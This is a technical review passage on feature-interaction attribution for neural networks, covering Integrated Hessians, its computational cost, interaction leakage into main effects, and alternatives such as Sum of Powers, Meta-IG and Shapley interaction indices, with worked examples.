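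*H-Sets* (2026) introduced a method that searches image classifiers for groups of interacting pixels. Its supplement replaces SoftPlus with a curve built from √(z² + 0.001) to make the explanations less noisy. As printed, the curve's slope climbs to 1 just below zero, drops back to 0 and climbs to 1 again. Automatic differentiation misses the drop, so it computes a total curvature of 2 at each kink, compared with 1 for ReLU. This may matter little to a method that only selects pixels above a threshold, but IH scores computed with this curve would no longer add up to the output.

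### Adding up the integral

No closed formula exists for the double integral on a real network. Janizek and colleagues replace it with a sum over a grid of k values for one integration variable and m for the other:

Γᵢⱼ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · (1/km) · Σₗ Σₚ (ℓ/k)(p/m) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ( x′ + (ℓ/k)(p/m)(x − x′) )

where ℓ runs from 1 to k and p from 1 to m. The diagonal needs a similar sum for its first-order term. To check the result, one adds up the table and compares it with f(x) − f(x′). Janizek and colleagues report that about 50 grid points were enough for most problems and that none needed more than 300. Larger models and inputs with more features needed more points.

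The check matters because this grid evaluates each step at its upper end and so overshoots. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with k = m, every entry is too large by a factor of (1 + 1/k)², which is an error of 31% with 49 points and 13% with 256. Evaluating each step at its midpoint gives the exact values in this example.

The double integral can also be written as a single integral with the weight −u ln u, so the score needs only one row of points. For the product model, sixteen midpoints give 0.2508, close to the exact value of 0.25. Each row of the table should sum to the IG score of its feature. Checking this takes little extra computation and is stricter than checking the grand total, because errors in different rows can't cancel.

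Smoother networks need fewer points. Janizek and colleagues prove that the number required for an error of ε is at most of order dβ²/ε, where d is the number of features; the corresponding bound for IG is of order dβ/ε. They compare the sums taken at the upper and lower ends of the steps, whose difference depends on how fast the second derivative changes along the line. For SoftPlus, that rate grows with β².

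The proof covers only a network with a single SoftPlus unit and no constant term. The evidence for deeper networks is a small experiment with two untrained networks, of five and ten hidden layers, and ten random inputs of 100 features each. Lowering β from 20 to 1 made the table add up correctly with fewer points, especially in the deeper network. The experiment checked the table's total against the output of the smoothed network, so it measures only numerical error and gives no reason to prefer a low β for explaining the original ReLU network.

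### From coordinates to words

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding, which in DistilBERT has 768 entries. The gradient is defined for these numbers but not for the word itself, so Janizek and colleagues compute scores for the embedding coordinates and add them up. The score of a word pair is the sum over all 768² (about 590,000) pairs of one coordinate from each word. A word's main effect likewise includes all the interactions among its own coordinates. They used the embedding of the padding token as the baseline and 256 points for the calculation.

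A program can compute many of these terms together. Let δᵢ be the vector that holds the displacement of word i from its baseline and zeros for all other words. At each point on the line, the contribution of words i and j is δᵢᵀHδⱼ, where H is the Hessian. The program can compute Hδⱼ, a Hessian–vector product, without forming H. It computes the gradient of f, takes its inner product with δⱼ, and differentiates the result. One product yields the contributions of word j paired with every word in the sentence, so a sentence of n words takes n products per point.

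*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) counts the matrix multiplications in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. It estimates that one Hessian–vector product takes about as much compute as three gradient computations, or nine forward passes. This estimate is for derivatives with respect to the weights. Derivatives with respect to the inputs should take somewhat less compute because they can skip the weight gradients.

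### The timing test

Janizek and colleagues timed Integrated Hessians against competing methods on networks with five layers of 128 SoftPlus units and 5, 50 or 500 input features. They used each method to score all pairs of features for 1,000 samples. With 500 features, Integrated Hessians was faster than several methods that use only forward passes.

The widest gap was with the Shapley interaction index, which averages a pair's interaction over all the ways of switching the other features on and off. The number of forward passes needed to calculate it exactly doubles with each added feature. Janizek and colleagues instead estimated each pair's score from 200 random samples, but still had to abandon the run at 500 features, which they projected would take 1,000 hours. That projection is plausible because 500 features form 124,750 pairs, and with four evaluations for each of 200 samples for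 each pair, one explanation requires about 100 million forward passes.

But that figure reflects a wasteful estimator that scores each pair separately. Newer software can reuse the same model evaluations for many scores. Baniecki and colleagues recommend shapiq, a library of such estimators, when there are 20 or more features.

*Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) notes that a full d × d Hessian takes about d gradient computations, since each one fills a whole row. Integrated Hessians, which evaluates the Hessian at k points, therefore needs on the order of kd computations. Janizek and colleagues, who developed the method, give a higher estimate of order kd² passes, against d² for simpler methods, and credit its speed to the parallel hardware that evaluates Hessians. The lower count is a better explanation, because kd grows more slowly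 with the number of features than d², while the forward passes used by the simpler methods run in parallel just as easily.

For short inputs, though, Integrated Hessians takes more compute than pure pairwise interactions. The pure pairwise interactions of 20 words take 211 forward passes: one for the baseline, 20 for single words and 190 for pairs. Integrated Hessians with 16 points takes 320 Hessian–vector products, equivalent to almost 2,900 forward passes. At the same conversion rate, the two methods take equal compute at about 290 words, and at 1,000 words Integrated Hessians takes less than a third of the compute.

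### Second derivatives in transformers

The attention layers of a transformer relate every token (a word or word piece) to every other, which produces a table of N × N numbers for a text of N tokens. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention process the table in small tiles and never store it whole. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reports that none of the accelerated attention routines in PyTorch, the most widely used software for neural networks, can compute second derivatives. A program that needs them must use a version that stores the full tables. On a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, that version fails at 8,192 tokens for a single attention layer the size of GPT-2 Small's.

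Recent work has reduced the time and memory needed to compute second derivatives, mostly for training methods that also differentiate through a gradient. *GradMem* (2026), which stores a text in a model's memory by gradient descent, uses a custom routine for these derivatives. At 1,024 tokens, the routine cut the time of a backward pass from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds and peak memory use from about 60 to 30 GB.

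Givans and colleagues extended FlashAttention's tiling to second derivatives. Some of the results are sums along the rows of the attention table and others are sums down its columns, so their exact algorithm makes one pass over the rows, saves two numbers for each, and uses them in a second pass over the columns. With this method, an isolated attention layer could handle 262,144 tokens on the same 80 GB card. In complete models, where attention is only part of the work, second-order steps ran 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than with the best exact alternative that fitted in memory.

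On Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, the time for a second-order step on 4,096 tokens fell from 653 to 247 milliseconds, and memory use fell from 152 to 40 GB. These steps were Hessian–vector products for the weights rather than the inputs, so they give only a rough estimate for explanations. A full table for 4,096 tokens requires 4,096 products per point. With 16 points and 247 milliseconds per product, one prediction takes about four and a half hours, and the table has almost 17 million entries. Computing one chosen token's interactions with all the others takes only 16 products, or about four seconds. On long texts, it is therefore practical to compute the interactions of a particular word, but not the whole table.

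### Approximating or avoiding the Hessian

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives to score the tokens of a prompt for their influence on the next token. They call the full Hessian infeasible. For 512 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, as in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, it has more than four trillion entries. HETA instead takes a vector with random values of +1 and −1 in one token's coordinates, multiplies it by the Hessian, and uses only that token's part of the result to compute a single sensitivity for it. The product also contains the token's interactions with all other tokens, but HETA discards them, so it gives no pairwise scores.

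To save more time, Pramanik and colleagues tried keeping only the 64 strongest directions of the Hessian, and computing second derivatives in only six layers. For 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens on GPT-J, they report:

| Variant | Seconds | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 455 | 0.61 |
| 64 directions | 330 | 0.59 |
| Six layers | 305 | 0.57 |
| Squared gradients, no Hessian | 240 | 0.52 |

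Faithfulness here measures how much the prediction worsens when the highest-scoring tokens are removed. The reported times look too short for the procedure as described. HETA also masks each token in turn, which takes 512 forward passes per prompt. On the single A100 that Pramanik and colleagues used, those passes alone should take about ten seconds at full speed, but the reported total is less than half a second. The times are at best a guide to the relative speed of the variants.

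For prompts of 2,048 tokens, splitting the text into overlapping windows of 512 cut the reported time from 1,230 to 690 seconds but lowered faithfulness from 0.58 to 0.54. Windows would harm a pairwise method more, because it couldn't score two tokens that never share a window. Keeping the strongest directions looks more promising for pairs, since it needs far fewer products than there are tokens and still covers the whole text. However, Pramanik and colleagues tested it only on scores for single tokens.

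Images pose the same problem on a larger scale. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs and therefore more than 22 billion ordered pairs. *H-Sets* computes only selected rows of the Hessian, at the input rather than along a path. It starts from a pixel with a high IG score, keeps the pixels that interact strongly with it, and repeats the search from each of those. Each added pixel requires another evaluation, so *H-Sets* caps the number at 2,000 by default. Even so, explaining one ImageNet photograph took 16 to 46 seconds on average, depending on the network, while IG took a quarter of a second or less.

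Baniecki and colleagues recompute a feature's score with some of the other features set to the baseline. This requires no second derivatives, so the method works on networks with kinks without smoothing them. In ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the IG score of x₁ is ½ when x₂ is on and 0 when it is off, so x₂ contributes ½ to the score of x₁. The amount of computation depends instead on the number of feature combinations. With fewer than 20 features, they evaluate every combination. With more, they sample combinations, which works well for a moderate number of features when the user wants scores for many of them. If there are many features and only a few are of interest, they recommend fitting a separate regression to the sampled scores for each feature of interest.

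## Does the score separate an interaction from the effects of single features?

In the product model x₁x₂ with a baseline of zeros, the whole output at (1, 1) is interaction, but IH puts half of it on the diagonal of its table, in the entries that Janizek and colleagues interpret as main effects. This is the main theoretical objection to the method. *A Unifying Framework to the Analysis of Interaction Methods using Synergy Functions* (2023), the published version of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's preprint on synergy functions, compares interaction methods by how each one distributes pure interactions among features and groups.

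### One pure effect for every group

Let f(T) be the model's output when the features in the group T have their input values and all others are at the baseline. The Möbius transform gives every group S a pure effect p(S):

p(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(T), summed over all subsets T of S, including the empty one

Here |S| is the number of features in S. For a single feature, the formula gives the change in output when that feature alone is switched on. For a pair, it gives the pure pairwise interaction. For three features it has eight terms:

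p(1,2,3) = f(1,2,3) − f(1,2) − f(1,3) − f(2,3) + f(1) + f(2) + f(3) − f(baseline)

The transform loses no information about the on-off outputs, because f(S) is the sum of the pure effects of all subsets of S, counting the baseline output as the effect of the empty group.

John Harsanyi used the same quantity in 1963 for games in which each player either takes part or does not. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat each pure effect as a function of the input x and call it a synergy function. For the model a + bx₁² + c·sin x₂ + dx₁x₂² with a baseline of zeros, the synergy functions are a for the empty group, bx₁² for feature 1, c·sin x₂ for feature 2 and dx₁x₂² for the pair. A synergy function depends on all the features in its group and no others, and it is zero whenever any of them is at the baseline. Every model can be written as a sum of synergy functions in exactly one way.

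The uniqueness theorem of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concerns methods that score every possible group of features. It states that synergy functions are the only such method with four properties:

- Completeness: the scores of all non-empty groups sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- Null feature: a group scores zero if it contains a feature that the model ignores.
- Limited linearity: if a group scores zero in one model, adding that model to another does not change the group's score in the other.
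- Baseline test: a group scores zero if the output is constant whenever all features outside the group are at the baseline.

The proof builds the scores up from small groups to large ones. For each group S, it uses a simplified model in which every feature outside S stays at the baseline. The original and simplified models agree whenever those outside features are at the baseline, so S scores zero in the difference between the models. Limited linearity therefore gives S the same score in both models. In the simplified model, only S and its subsets can have non-zero scores, and these must sum to f(S) − f(baseline). For a single feature, this sum is its score. For a pair, subtracting the two single scores leaves the four-term formula, and larger groups follow in the same way.

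The theorem does not directly rule out IH, which scores only single features and pairs. A complete pairwise method has to include the effects of larger groups in those scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore adapt the baseline test to methods with a maximum group size: if a group is within that size, none of its pure interaction may be assigned to a smaller group. The product x₁x₂ is a pure interaction of a pair, which is within IH's maximum size. IH fails the test because it assigns part of this product to its diagonal entries, which score single features.

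### The baseline has to mean absence

The argument for the baseline test is that a feature at its baseline value is absent, so if x₁ has no effect while x₂ is absent, x₁ has no individual effect to report. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, and that these explanations may be poorly suited to such models.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the decomposition. At the input (2, 2), the product x₁x₂ is 4. From a baseline of (0, 0), all of it is interaction. From a baseline of (1, 1), the output rises by 3, from 1 to 4. Each feature alone accounts for 1 of this rise, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 1. In both cases, IH assigns half of the interaction to the single features. That is 2 of the total rise of 4 from the first baseline, and ½ of the total rise of 3 from the second.

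There are also ways to represent a feature's absence without a fixed value. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues introduce three decompositions based on functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that splits a function into effects of single features and groups. One way to remove a feature is to average the output over its possible values. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) is 1 with both features present, averages ½ with one removed, and averages ¼ with both removed. The two main effects and the interaction are then ¼ each. Leakage is therefore always relative to a particular definition of absence.

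### How much leaks

For smooth models, a simple rule gives the size of the leak. A Taylor series writes a function as a sum of monomials, which are products of powers of the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Let mᵢ be the power of feature i in a monomial and |m| the sum of all the powers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that a method is linear and that its scores for a partial Taylor series approach its scores for the full function as more terms are added. Under these assumptions, the method's scores for monomials completely determine the method.

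IG and IH divide a monomial in proportion to its exponents, as in the example of (x₁ + x₂)³. IG gives feature i the share mᵢ/|m|, where mᵢ is the exponent of xᵢ and |m| is the sum of the exponents. IH applies IG a second time, which multiplies this share by mⱼ/|m|. The ordered pair (i, j) therefore gets mᵢmⱼ/|m|², the unordered pair gets twice that, and the diagonal entry of feature i gets mᵢ²/|m|². IG is the only linear and continuous method that divides monomials by its rule, and the same holds for IH and its rule.

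The theorem has a gap. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state that the Taylor series of every real-analytic function converges over the whole range of inputs, but this is false for common activation functions. The sigmoid's Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs within π of zero, and that of SoftPlus with β = 10 only within about 0.31. The conclusion still holds for IG and IH if we replace the Taylor series with other polynomials. This works because, on a bounded range, polynomials can approximate any smooth function together with its first and second derivatives, and the scores depend continuously on those derivatives.

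For a pure interaction between two features that consists of one monomial, the rule gives these shares:

| Interaction | IG shares of x₁ and x₂ | Diagonal of the IH table | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| x₁x₂² | 33%, 67% | 56% | 44% |
| x₁⁴x₂ | 80%, 20% | 68% | 32% |
| x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ | 99%, 1% | 98% | 2% |

The diagonal never gets less than half, and its share grows as the powers become more unequal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the last example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, to show an advantage of IG over the Shapley value, which divides the output equally between the two features. They find the equal split unsophisticated because x₁ has a far higher power. The equal split is defensible, though, since removing either feature reduces the output to zero. IG's division may have merits for single-feature scores, but it causes IH to assign almost no interaction to a function that is entirely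 interaction.

Different interactions lose different fractions of their value, so IH scores can rank pairs in the wrong order. In x₁x₂ + 1.2x₃⁴x₄ at an input of all ones, the second pair has the larger pure interaction (1.2 versus 1) but the smaller IH score (0.38 versus 0.5).

Leakage also distorts the diagonal entries. In x₁ − 4x₁x₂ at (1, 1), feature 1 alone raises the output by 1. The interaction is −4, and a quarter of it is added to feature 1's diagonal entry, which becomes 0 instead of 1. The same leakage explains why the diagonal entries in the exclusive-or table are ½, although each feature alone raises the output by 1.

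Integrated Hessians also credits single features with part of an interaction within individual network units. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the diagonal terms receive 65% of the output as the smoothed function approaches ReLU, although neither feature changes the output alone.

Baniecki and colleagues looked for leakage in a one-layer transformer with 760 parameters, trained to add or subtract two whole numbers between −9 and 9. They also trained it to predict the average answer over the possibilities when a special token replaces an unknown symbol. A minus sign alone should have no effect, because positive and negative numbers are equally likely to follow it. IH correctly highlighted the interaction between the minus sign and the number after it, but also gave the minus sign an individual effect.

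### The information is not on the line

One might hope to correct the IH table after computing it, for example by doubling the off-diagonal entries. This works for x₁x₂, but no correction of the table works in general. Consider the model

f(x) = x₁x₂ + ½(x₁ − x₂)⁴

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). On the line between them x₁ = x₂, so the second term is zero and so are its first and second derivatives. The model therefore has exactly the same IG scores and IH table as x₁x₂. But at (1, 0) and (0, 1) the second term adds ½. The outputs are 0 with both features off, ½ with either one on and 1 with both on, so the main effects are ½ each and the pure interaction is zero.

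The product and this model have the same IH table, but their pure interactions are 1 and 0, respectively. IH cannot distinguish them because it depends only on derivatives along the line, while the pure interaction also depends on the outputs at the other two corners. Any method that separates interactions from the effects of single features has to evaluate the model with some features on and others off.

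### Augmented Integrated Hessians

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn first repair IH by taking the small groups out of its hands. Their augmented version computes the pure effects of all single features and pairs directly and assigns each one to its own group. It then subtracts these effects from the model and applies ordinary IH to the remainder, which contains only interactions among three or more features:

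augmented score of T = p(T) + IH score of T in the remainder

where T is a single feature or a pair. With only two features, the remainder is zero and the scores are exactly the pure effects.

Computing the remainder for a pair takes less work than the definition suggests. Of all the effects subtracted from the model, only the pair's own depends on both features. By linearity, the score is

p(i, j) + 2Γᵢⱼ(x) − 2Γᵢⱼ(z)

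where z is the input with every feature except i and j set to the baseline. The last two terms measure how much the pair's IH score changes when the other features join in.

Each pair has a different z, so each needs its own path. With 20 words and 16 points per path, the 190 pairs require 3,040 Hessian–vector products in addition to the 320 for ordinary IH. Computing the pure effects also takes 211 forward passes.

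Augmented IH still attributes part of an interaction to single features when more than two features interact. In x₁x₂x₃, no feature has any effect alone, but the method assigns 1/9 of the output to each feature and 2/9 to each pair, so a third of the three-way interaction appears as main effects. This does not violate the adapted baseline test, which covers only interactions between two features.

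### Sum of Powers

A second method, Sum of Powers, avoids this remaining leak. It also assigns the pure effects of single features and pairs to their own groups, but it divides larger interactions among pairs only. If a monomial contains s features, with s greater than 2, each pair among them receives the share

(mᵢ + mⱼ) / ((s − 1)·|m|)

In a group of s features, each feature belongs to s − 1 pairs, so dividing by s − 1 makes the shares add up to one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call such a method top-distributing because, when an interaction involves too many features to score directly, the method divides it among the largest groups it can score. The Shapley–Taylor index also does this, but gives each of those groups an equal share.

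For x₁x₂x₃² at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the methods divide the output of 1 as follows:

| Method | x₁, x₂, x₃ alone | Pair 1, 2 | Pair 1, 3 | Pair 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH and augmented IH | 1/16, 1/16, 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sum of Powers | 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The zeros for single features are correct under the baseline definition of absence. The pairwise scores are not, because all three pure pairwise interactions are also zero. Sum of Powers separates the effects of single features from interactions, but not pairwise interactions from three-way ones.

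For a non-polynomial model, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn calculate a pair's score from IG scores and Shapley values. They keep feature i at its input value and turn each of the other features on or off. Each combination gives an input for which they can compute the IG score of i. The Shapley value of j is the average change in that score when j is turned on. They then repeat the calculation with i and j swapped and add the two results.

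### Holding one feature fixed

Baniecki and colleagues derive the same calculation differently and keep the two results separate. They attribute both leakage and the IH table's symmetry to a path that moves the two features together. When IH explains the score of x₁, it also varies x₁, so it attributes part of the interaction to x₁ itself. Holding x₁ fixed prevents this.

Let φᵢ(S) be the attribution of feature i when only the features in S are on. This can come from IG or any other attribution method that works on inputs with some features removed. The influence of feature j on feature i, which they call a meta-attribution, is

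φⱼ→ᵢ = average of φᵢ(S ∪ {i, j}) − φᵢ(S ∪ {i})

The average is over all orders in which the n − 1 features other than i can be switched on, and S contains the features that come before j in each order. This average is the Shapley value of j in a game whose payoff is the attribution of i. The individual effect of i is φᵢ({i}), its attribution when all other features are off.

With two features, there is nothing to average. Take f = x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. IG gives x₁ the score x₁ + x₁x₂²/3, which is 4/3 with x₂ on and 1 with x₂ off. The individual effect of x₁ is therefore 1, and the influence of x₂ on it is ⅓. IG gives x₂ the score 2x₁x₂²/3, which is ⅔ with x₁ on and zero with x₁ off. So x₂ has no individual effect, and the influence of x₁ on it is ⅔. Baniecki and colleagues call this version Meta-IG and compare it with the other methods on this function:

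| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Pair | How the pair's score divides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH | 10/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 in each direction |
| Sum of Powers | 1 | 0 | 1 | One undivided score |
| Meta-IG | 1 | 0 | 1 | ⅓ from x₂ to x₁, ⅔ from x₁ to x₂ |

IH gives x₂ an individual effect as large as the one it gives the pair, although x₂ does nothing without x₁. Augmented IH would have the same entries as Sum of Powers.

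Completeness explains why single-feature effects do not leak into Meta-IG's interaction scores. With two features, the IG scores when both are on add up to f(both) − f(baseline). The individual effects are f(first only) − f(baseline) and f(second only) − f(baseline). Subtracting both from that total leaves the pure pairwise interaction, which is the sum of the two influences.

The scores are directional because the two subtractions involve different attributions. Removing x₂ lowers the score of x₁ by ⅓, and removing x₁ lowers the score of x₂ by ⅔. The interaction itself has no direction. The scores differ because IG had already assigned two thirds of the interaction to x₂, not because x₁ affects x₂ twice as strongly as x₂ affects x₁ inside the model. Meta-attributions based on the Shapley value split the same interaction into ½ and ½.

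If a method overstates its attributions, the error also carries over to the interaction score. Gradient times input, which multiplies the slope at the input by the feature's value, gives both features of x₁ + x₁x₂² a score of 2 at (1, 1). These scores sum to 4, although the output is 2. The meta-attributions explain these scores faithfully, with an influence of 1 on x₁'s score and 2 on x₂'s. The pair therefore appears to contribute 3, when its pure interaction is 1.

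### What the two theorems establish

Baniecki and colleagues call a table of scores hierarchically efficient if each feature's attribution equals its individual effect plus the influences of all other features on it. Meta-attributions have this property for any attribution method, whether or not the method is complete. In the game for feature i, the Shapley values sum to i's attribution with all features on minus its attribution with only i on. The latter is i's individual effect, so adding it to the sum gives the full attribution.

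Their first theorem states that several older methods also have the property. If the two directions in the Sum of Powers table are kept separate, each row sums to a feature's IG score. Methods that apply an attribution method to itself, such as IH, decompose that method's single-feature scores. The common Shapley interaction indices decompose the Shapley value if each feature in a pair gets half of the pair's score.

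The second theorem connects meta-attributions to the methods that give each pair a single score. For IG, the individual effects equal those of Sum of Powers, and the influences in the two directions add up to the Sum of Powers score for the pair. Meta-attributions based on the Shapley value relate to the Shapley–Taylor index in the same way.

The proof for the Shapley value follows one pure interaction among s features. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/s of the interaction. With feature i fixed, the second step divides i's share equally among the other s − 1 features, so each direction of a pair gets 1/(s(s − 1)). The two directions together get 2/(s(s − 1)), so the interaction is divided equally among all the pairs in the group. Since the two directions are always equal, this version contains no more information than the Shapley–Taylor index.

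Meta-IG does not change a pair's total score under Sum of Powers either, but it keeps separate the two components that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn added together. The larger contribution of Baniecki and colleagues is to extend the construction to attribution methods other than IG, including ones based on a transformer's attention, for which the theory of monomials had not provided an interaction score.

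Both methods require more computation than IH when they use exact Shapley values. With 15 features there are 32,768 combinations of features turned on and off, and Meta-IG needs an IG calculation for each one. Sampling the combinations reduces the number of calculations but introduces random error. The theory of meta-attributions also assumes that removing a feature means setting it to a baseline, so it doesn't solve the problem of how to define a feature's absence.

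### The case for Integrated Hessians

The IH table is complete, and its rows sum to the IG scores. Janizek and colleagues consider completeness vital because without it the scale of the interaction scores would have no clear meaning. These properties are no reason to prefer IH to Sum of Powers or Meta-IG, which also have them.

A better argument is that IH applies IG consistently. In x₁x₂, the IG score of x₁ grows along the path because both features grow. If IG is the right way to divide an output between features, it is reasonable to divide this score the same way and give half of it to x₁. The diagonal entry is then the contribution of x₁ to its own attribution. It is misleading only if someone reads it as the effect that x₁ would have alone.

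Janizek and colleagues call the diagonal a main effect, which encourages readers to interpret it as the effect of a single feature. That interpretation is correct for an additive model. In other models, the diagonal can still contain interactions, because it is obtained by subtracting only the off-diagonal IH scores, and these hold only part of the interactions. Single-feature effects do not leak into the off-diagonal scores, so with exact integration, a non-zero off-diagonal score always means that the model is non-additive in those two features, even if the score's size is wrong.

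IH also avoids the mixed inputs that the repairs depend on. To find the individual effect of one word, augmented IH and Meta-IG evaluate the model on a sentence in which every other word is missing, which may be unlike anything in the training data. IH's intermediate points, which lie on a path between a baseline and a real input, can be just as unnatural. But a researcher who trusts that path enough to use IG can use IH without assuming that any other inputs are meaningful.

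Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, because different combinations of reasonable axioms single out different methods. They suggest a top-distributing method, such as Sum of Powers, for finding strong interactions of a chosen size, and a repeated method, such as augmented IH, for emphasising interactions of all sizes up to the chosen one. They do not claim that either of their own rules for monomials is the best of its kind. Economists who study cost sharing have long worked with several methods, each the only one to satisfy its own set of axioms.

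## How do the Shapley interaction indices differ from it?

Integrated Hessians takes derivatives along a single line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley interaction indices instead compare the model's outputs for different combinations of present and absent features, as the Shapley value does for single features, and use no derivatives.

All of them start from the four-term formula for a pure pairwise interaction but apply it while other features are on. Let T be any group of features that contains neither i nor j, and let f(T) be the output when only the features in T are on. The second difference of i and j in the presence of T is

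Δᵢⱼ(T) = f(T ∪ {i, j}) − f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T ∪ {j}) + f(T)

When T is empty, the second difference of features i and j is their pure pairwise interaction. For a larger T, it is the sum of the pure effects of every group consisting of i, j and a subset of T. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the second difference of features 1 and 2 is 0 when feature 3 is off and 1 when it is on. A pairwise score combines these values into one number, and the indices weight them differently.

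### The original index

Guillermo Owen proposed an index for pairs in 1972. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999 and gave it a set of axioms. Their Shapley interaction index fuses features i and j into a single player, puts this player and the other features in a random order, and takes the second difference with the preceding features on. With d features in total, the average over all orders is

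Iᵢⱼ = Σ_T [ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T)

In x₁x₂x₃, feature 3 comes before the fused pair in half of the orders, so each pair scores ½.

All the later indices share three of the axioms: linearity, symmetry (interchangeable features get equal scores) and the dummy axiom, which corresponds to the null-feature property of synergy functions. The fourth, the recursive axiom, requires the pair's score to equal the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other feature goes from absent to present. In the example, the Shapley value of x₁ is 0 if feature 2 is absent and ½ if it is always present, because the model is then x₁x₃, so the pair's score is ½. These four axioms, together with the requirement that single features get their Shapley values, determine the index.

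The Shapley interaction index is suited to measuring how much one feature changes another's importance, but its scores do not divide up the output. The Shapley values of the single features already add up to the whole difference from the baseline, before any pair scores are added. In a product of s features with an output of 1, each pair scores 1/(s − 1), so the pairs alone add up to s/2, which is ten times the output for 20 features.

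Dhamdhere and colleagues also criticise the index for its scores on majority votes. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of its three features are on. The second difference of any pair is 1 while the third feature is off and −1 while it is on, so the index gives every pair a score of zero. The zero is correct as an average change in importance, but it does not mean that the features act independently, since none has any effect alone.

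### Indices that add up to the output

Dhamdhere and colleagues drop the recursive axiom and require completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. They add an interaction distribution axiom: when the explanation covers single features and pairs, no part of a pure interaction may go to a single feature. The result is the Shapley–Taylor index. A single feature's score is its effect alone, and a pair's score is

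STᵢⱼ = (2/d) · Σ_T Δᵢⱼ(T) / C(d − 1, |T|)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This index also averages over random orders, but it keeps i and j separate and switches on only the features that precede both. Feature 3 precedes both of the others in a third of the orders, so each pair in x₁x₂x₃ scores ⅓. In the majority vote each pair also scores ⅓, and the three pairs account for the whole output.

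A different aim led Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, to a third index. They want the scores to predict the output for every combination of features. The prediction for a group S is the baseline output plus the scores of all single features and pairs inside S. Faith-Shap chooses the scores that minimise the squared prediction error over all groups, with the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

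for a group S. The predictions must be exact when all features are off and when all are on. If the explanation has no pair scores, the same regression gives the Shapley value. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among indices that solve a regression of this kind, Faith-Shap is the only one with linearity, symmetry, the dummy property and completeness. Its pair scores are

FSᵢⱼ = 6 · Σ_T [ (|T| + 1)! (d − |T| − 1)! / (d + 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T)

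For x₁x₂x₃, symmetry leaves one score a for each feature and one score b for each pair, with 3a + 3b = 1. The predicted output is a with one feature on and 2a + b with two on, but the true output is zero in both cases. The squared error is smallest when a = −1/6 and b = ½, which gives predictions of −1/6 and 1/6. The Shapley–Taylor scores predict 0 and ⅓, with twice the squared error. The −1/6 compensates for pair scores that are too large when only two features are on, so it isn't the effect of any feature alone.

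The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, form a sequence in which n is the largest group that gets a score. With n = 1 they are the Shapley values. With n = 2, each pair gets its original Shapley interaction index, and each feature gets its Shapley value minus half of the scores of all its pairs. The subtraction restores completeness. For larger n, the correction uses further constants, the Bernoulli numbers, of which −½ is the first. In x₁x₂x₃, the scores change as follows:

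| n | Each feature | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓ | – | – |
| 2 | −1/6 | ½ | – |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When n reaches the number of features, the scores are the pure effects from the Möbius transform. Raising n changes the scores only if the model contains interactions of the larger size, so the sequence can show how many features interact at once. Bordt and von Luxburg applied it to a classifier that predicts people's income from ten features. When they plotted the Shapley value of age against age, the points scattered around a curve, because each person's score also contained age's interactions with other features. The scatter shrank as n rose, and at n = 10 the score depended on age alone.

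### The same product under six methods

At (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the methods give x₁x₂x₃ these scores:

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | ½ | 1 |
| 2-Shapley values | −1/6 | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |

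The pure effects of all single features and pairs are zero here, so every number in the two middle columns is a share of a three-way interaction. Faith-Shap and the 2-Shapley values agree when there are three features but not when there are more. In a product of four features, Faith-Shap gives −1/5 to each feature and 3/10 to each pair, while the 2-Shapley values are −1/4 and 1/3.

Negative single-feature scores can mislead. In x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, each feature alone raises the output by 1, but both Faith-Shap and the 2-Shapley values give each feature a score of 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is above 6. Dhamdhere and colleagues raised this objection to subtracting pair scores from Shapley values. They print the score as 1 − c/3, but their own formula gives 1 − c/6.

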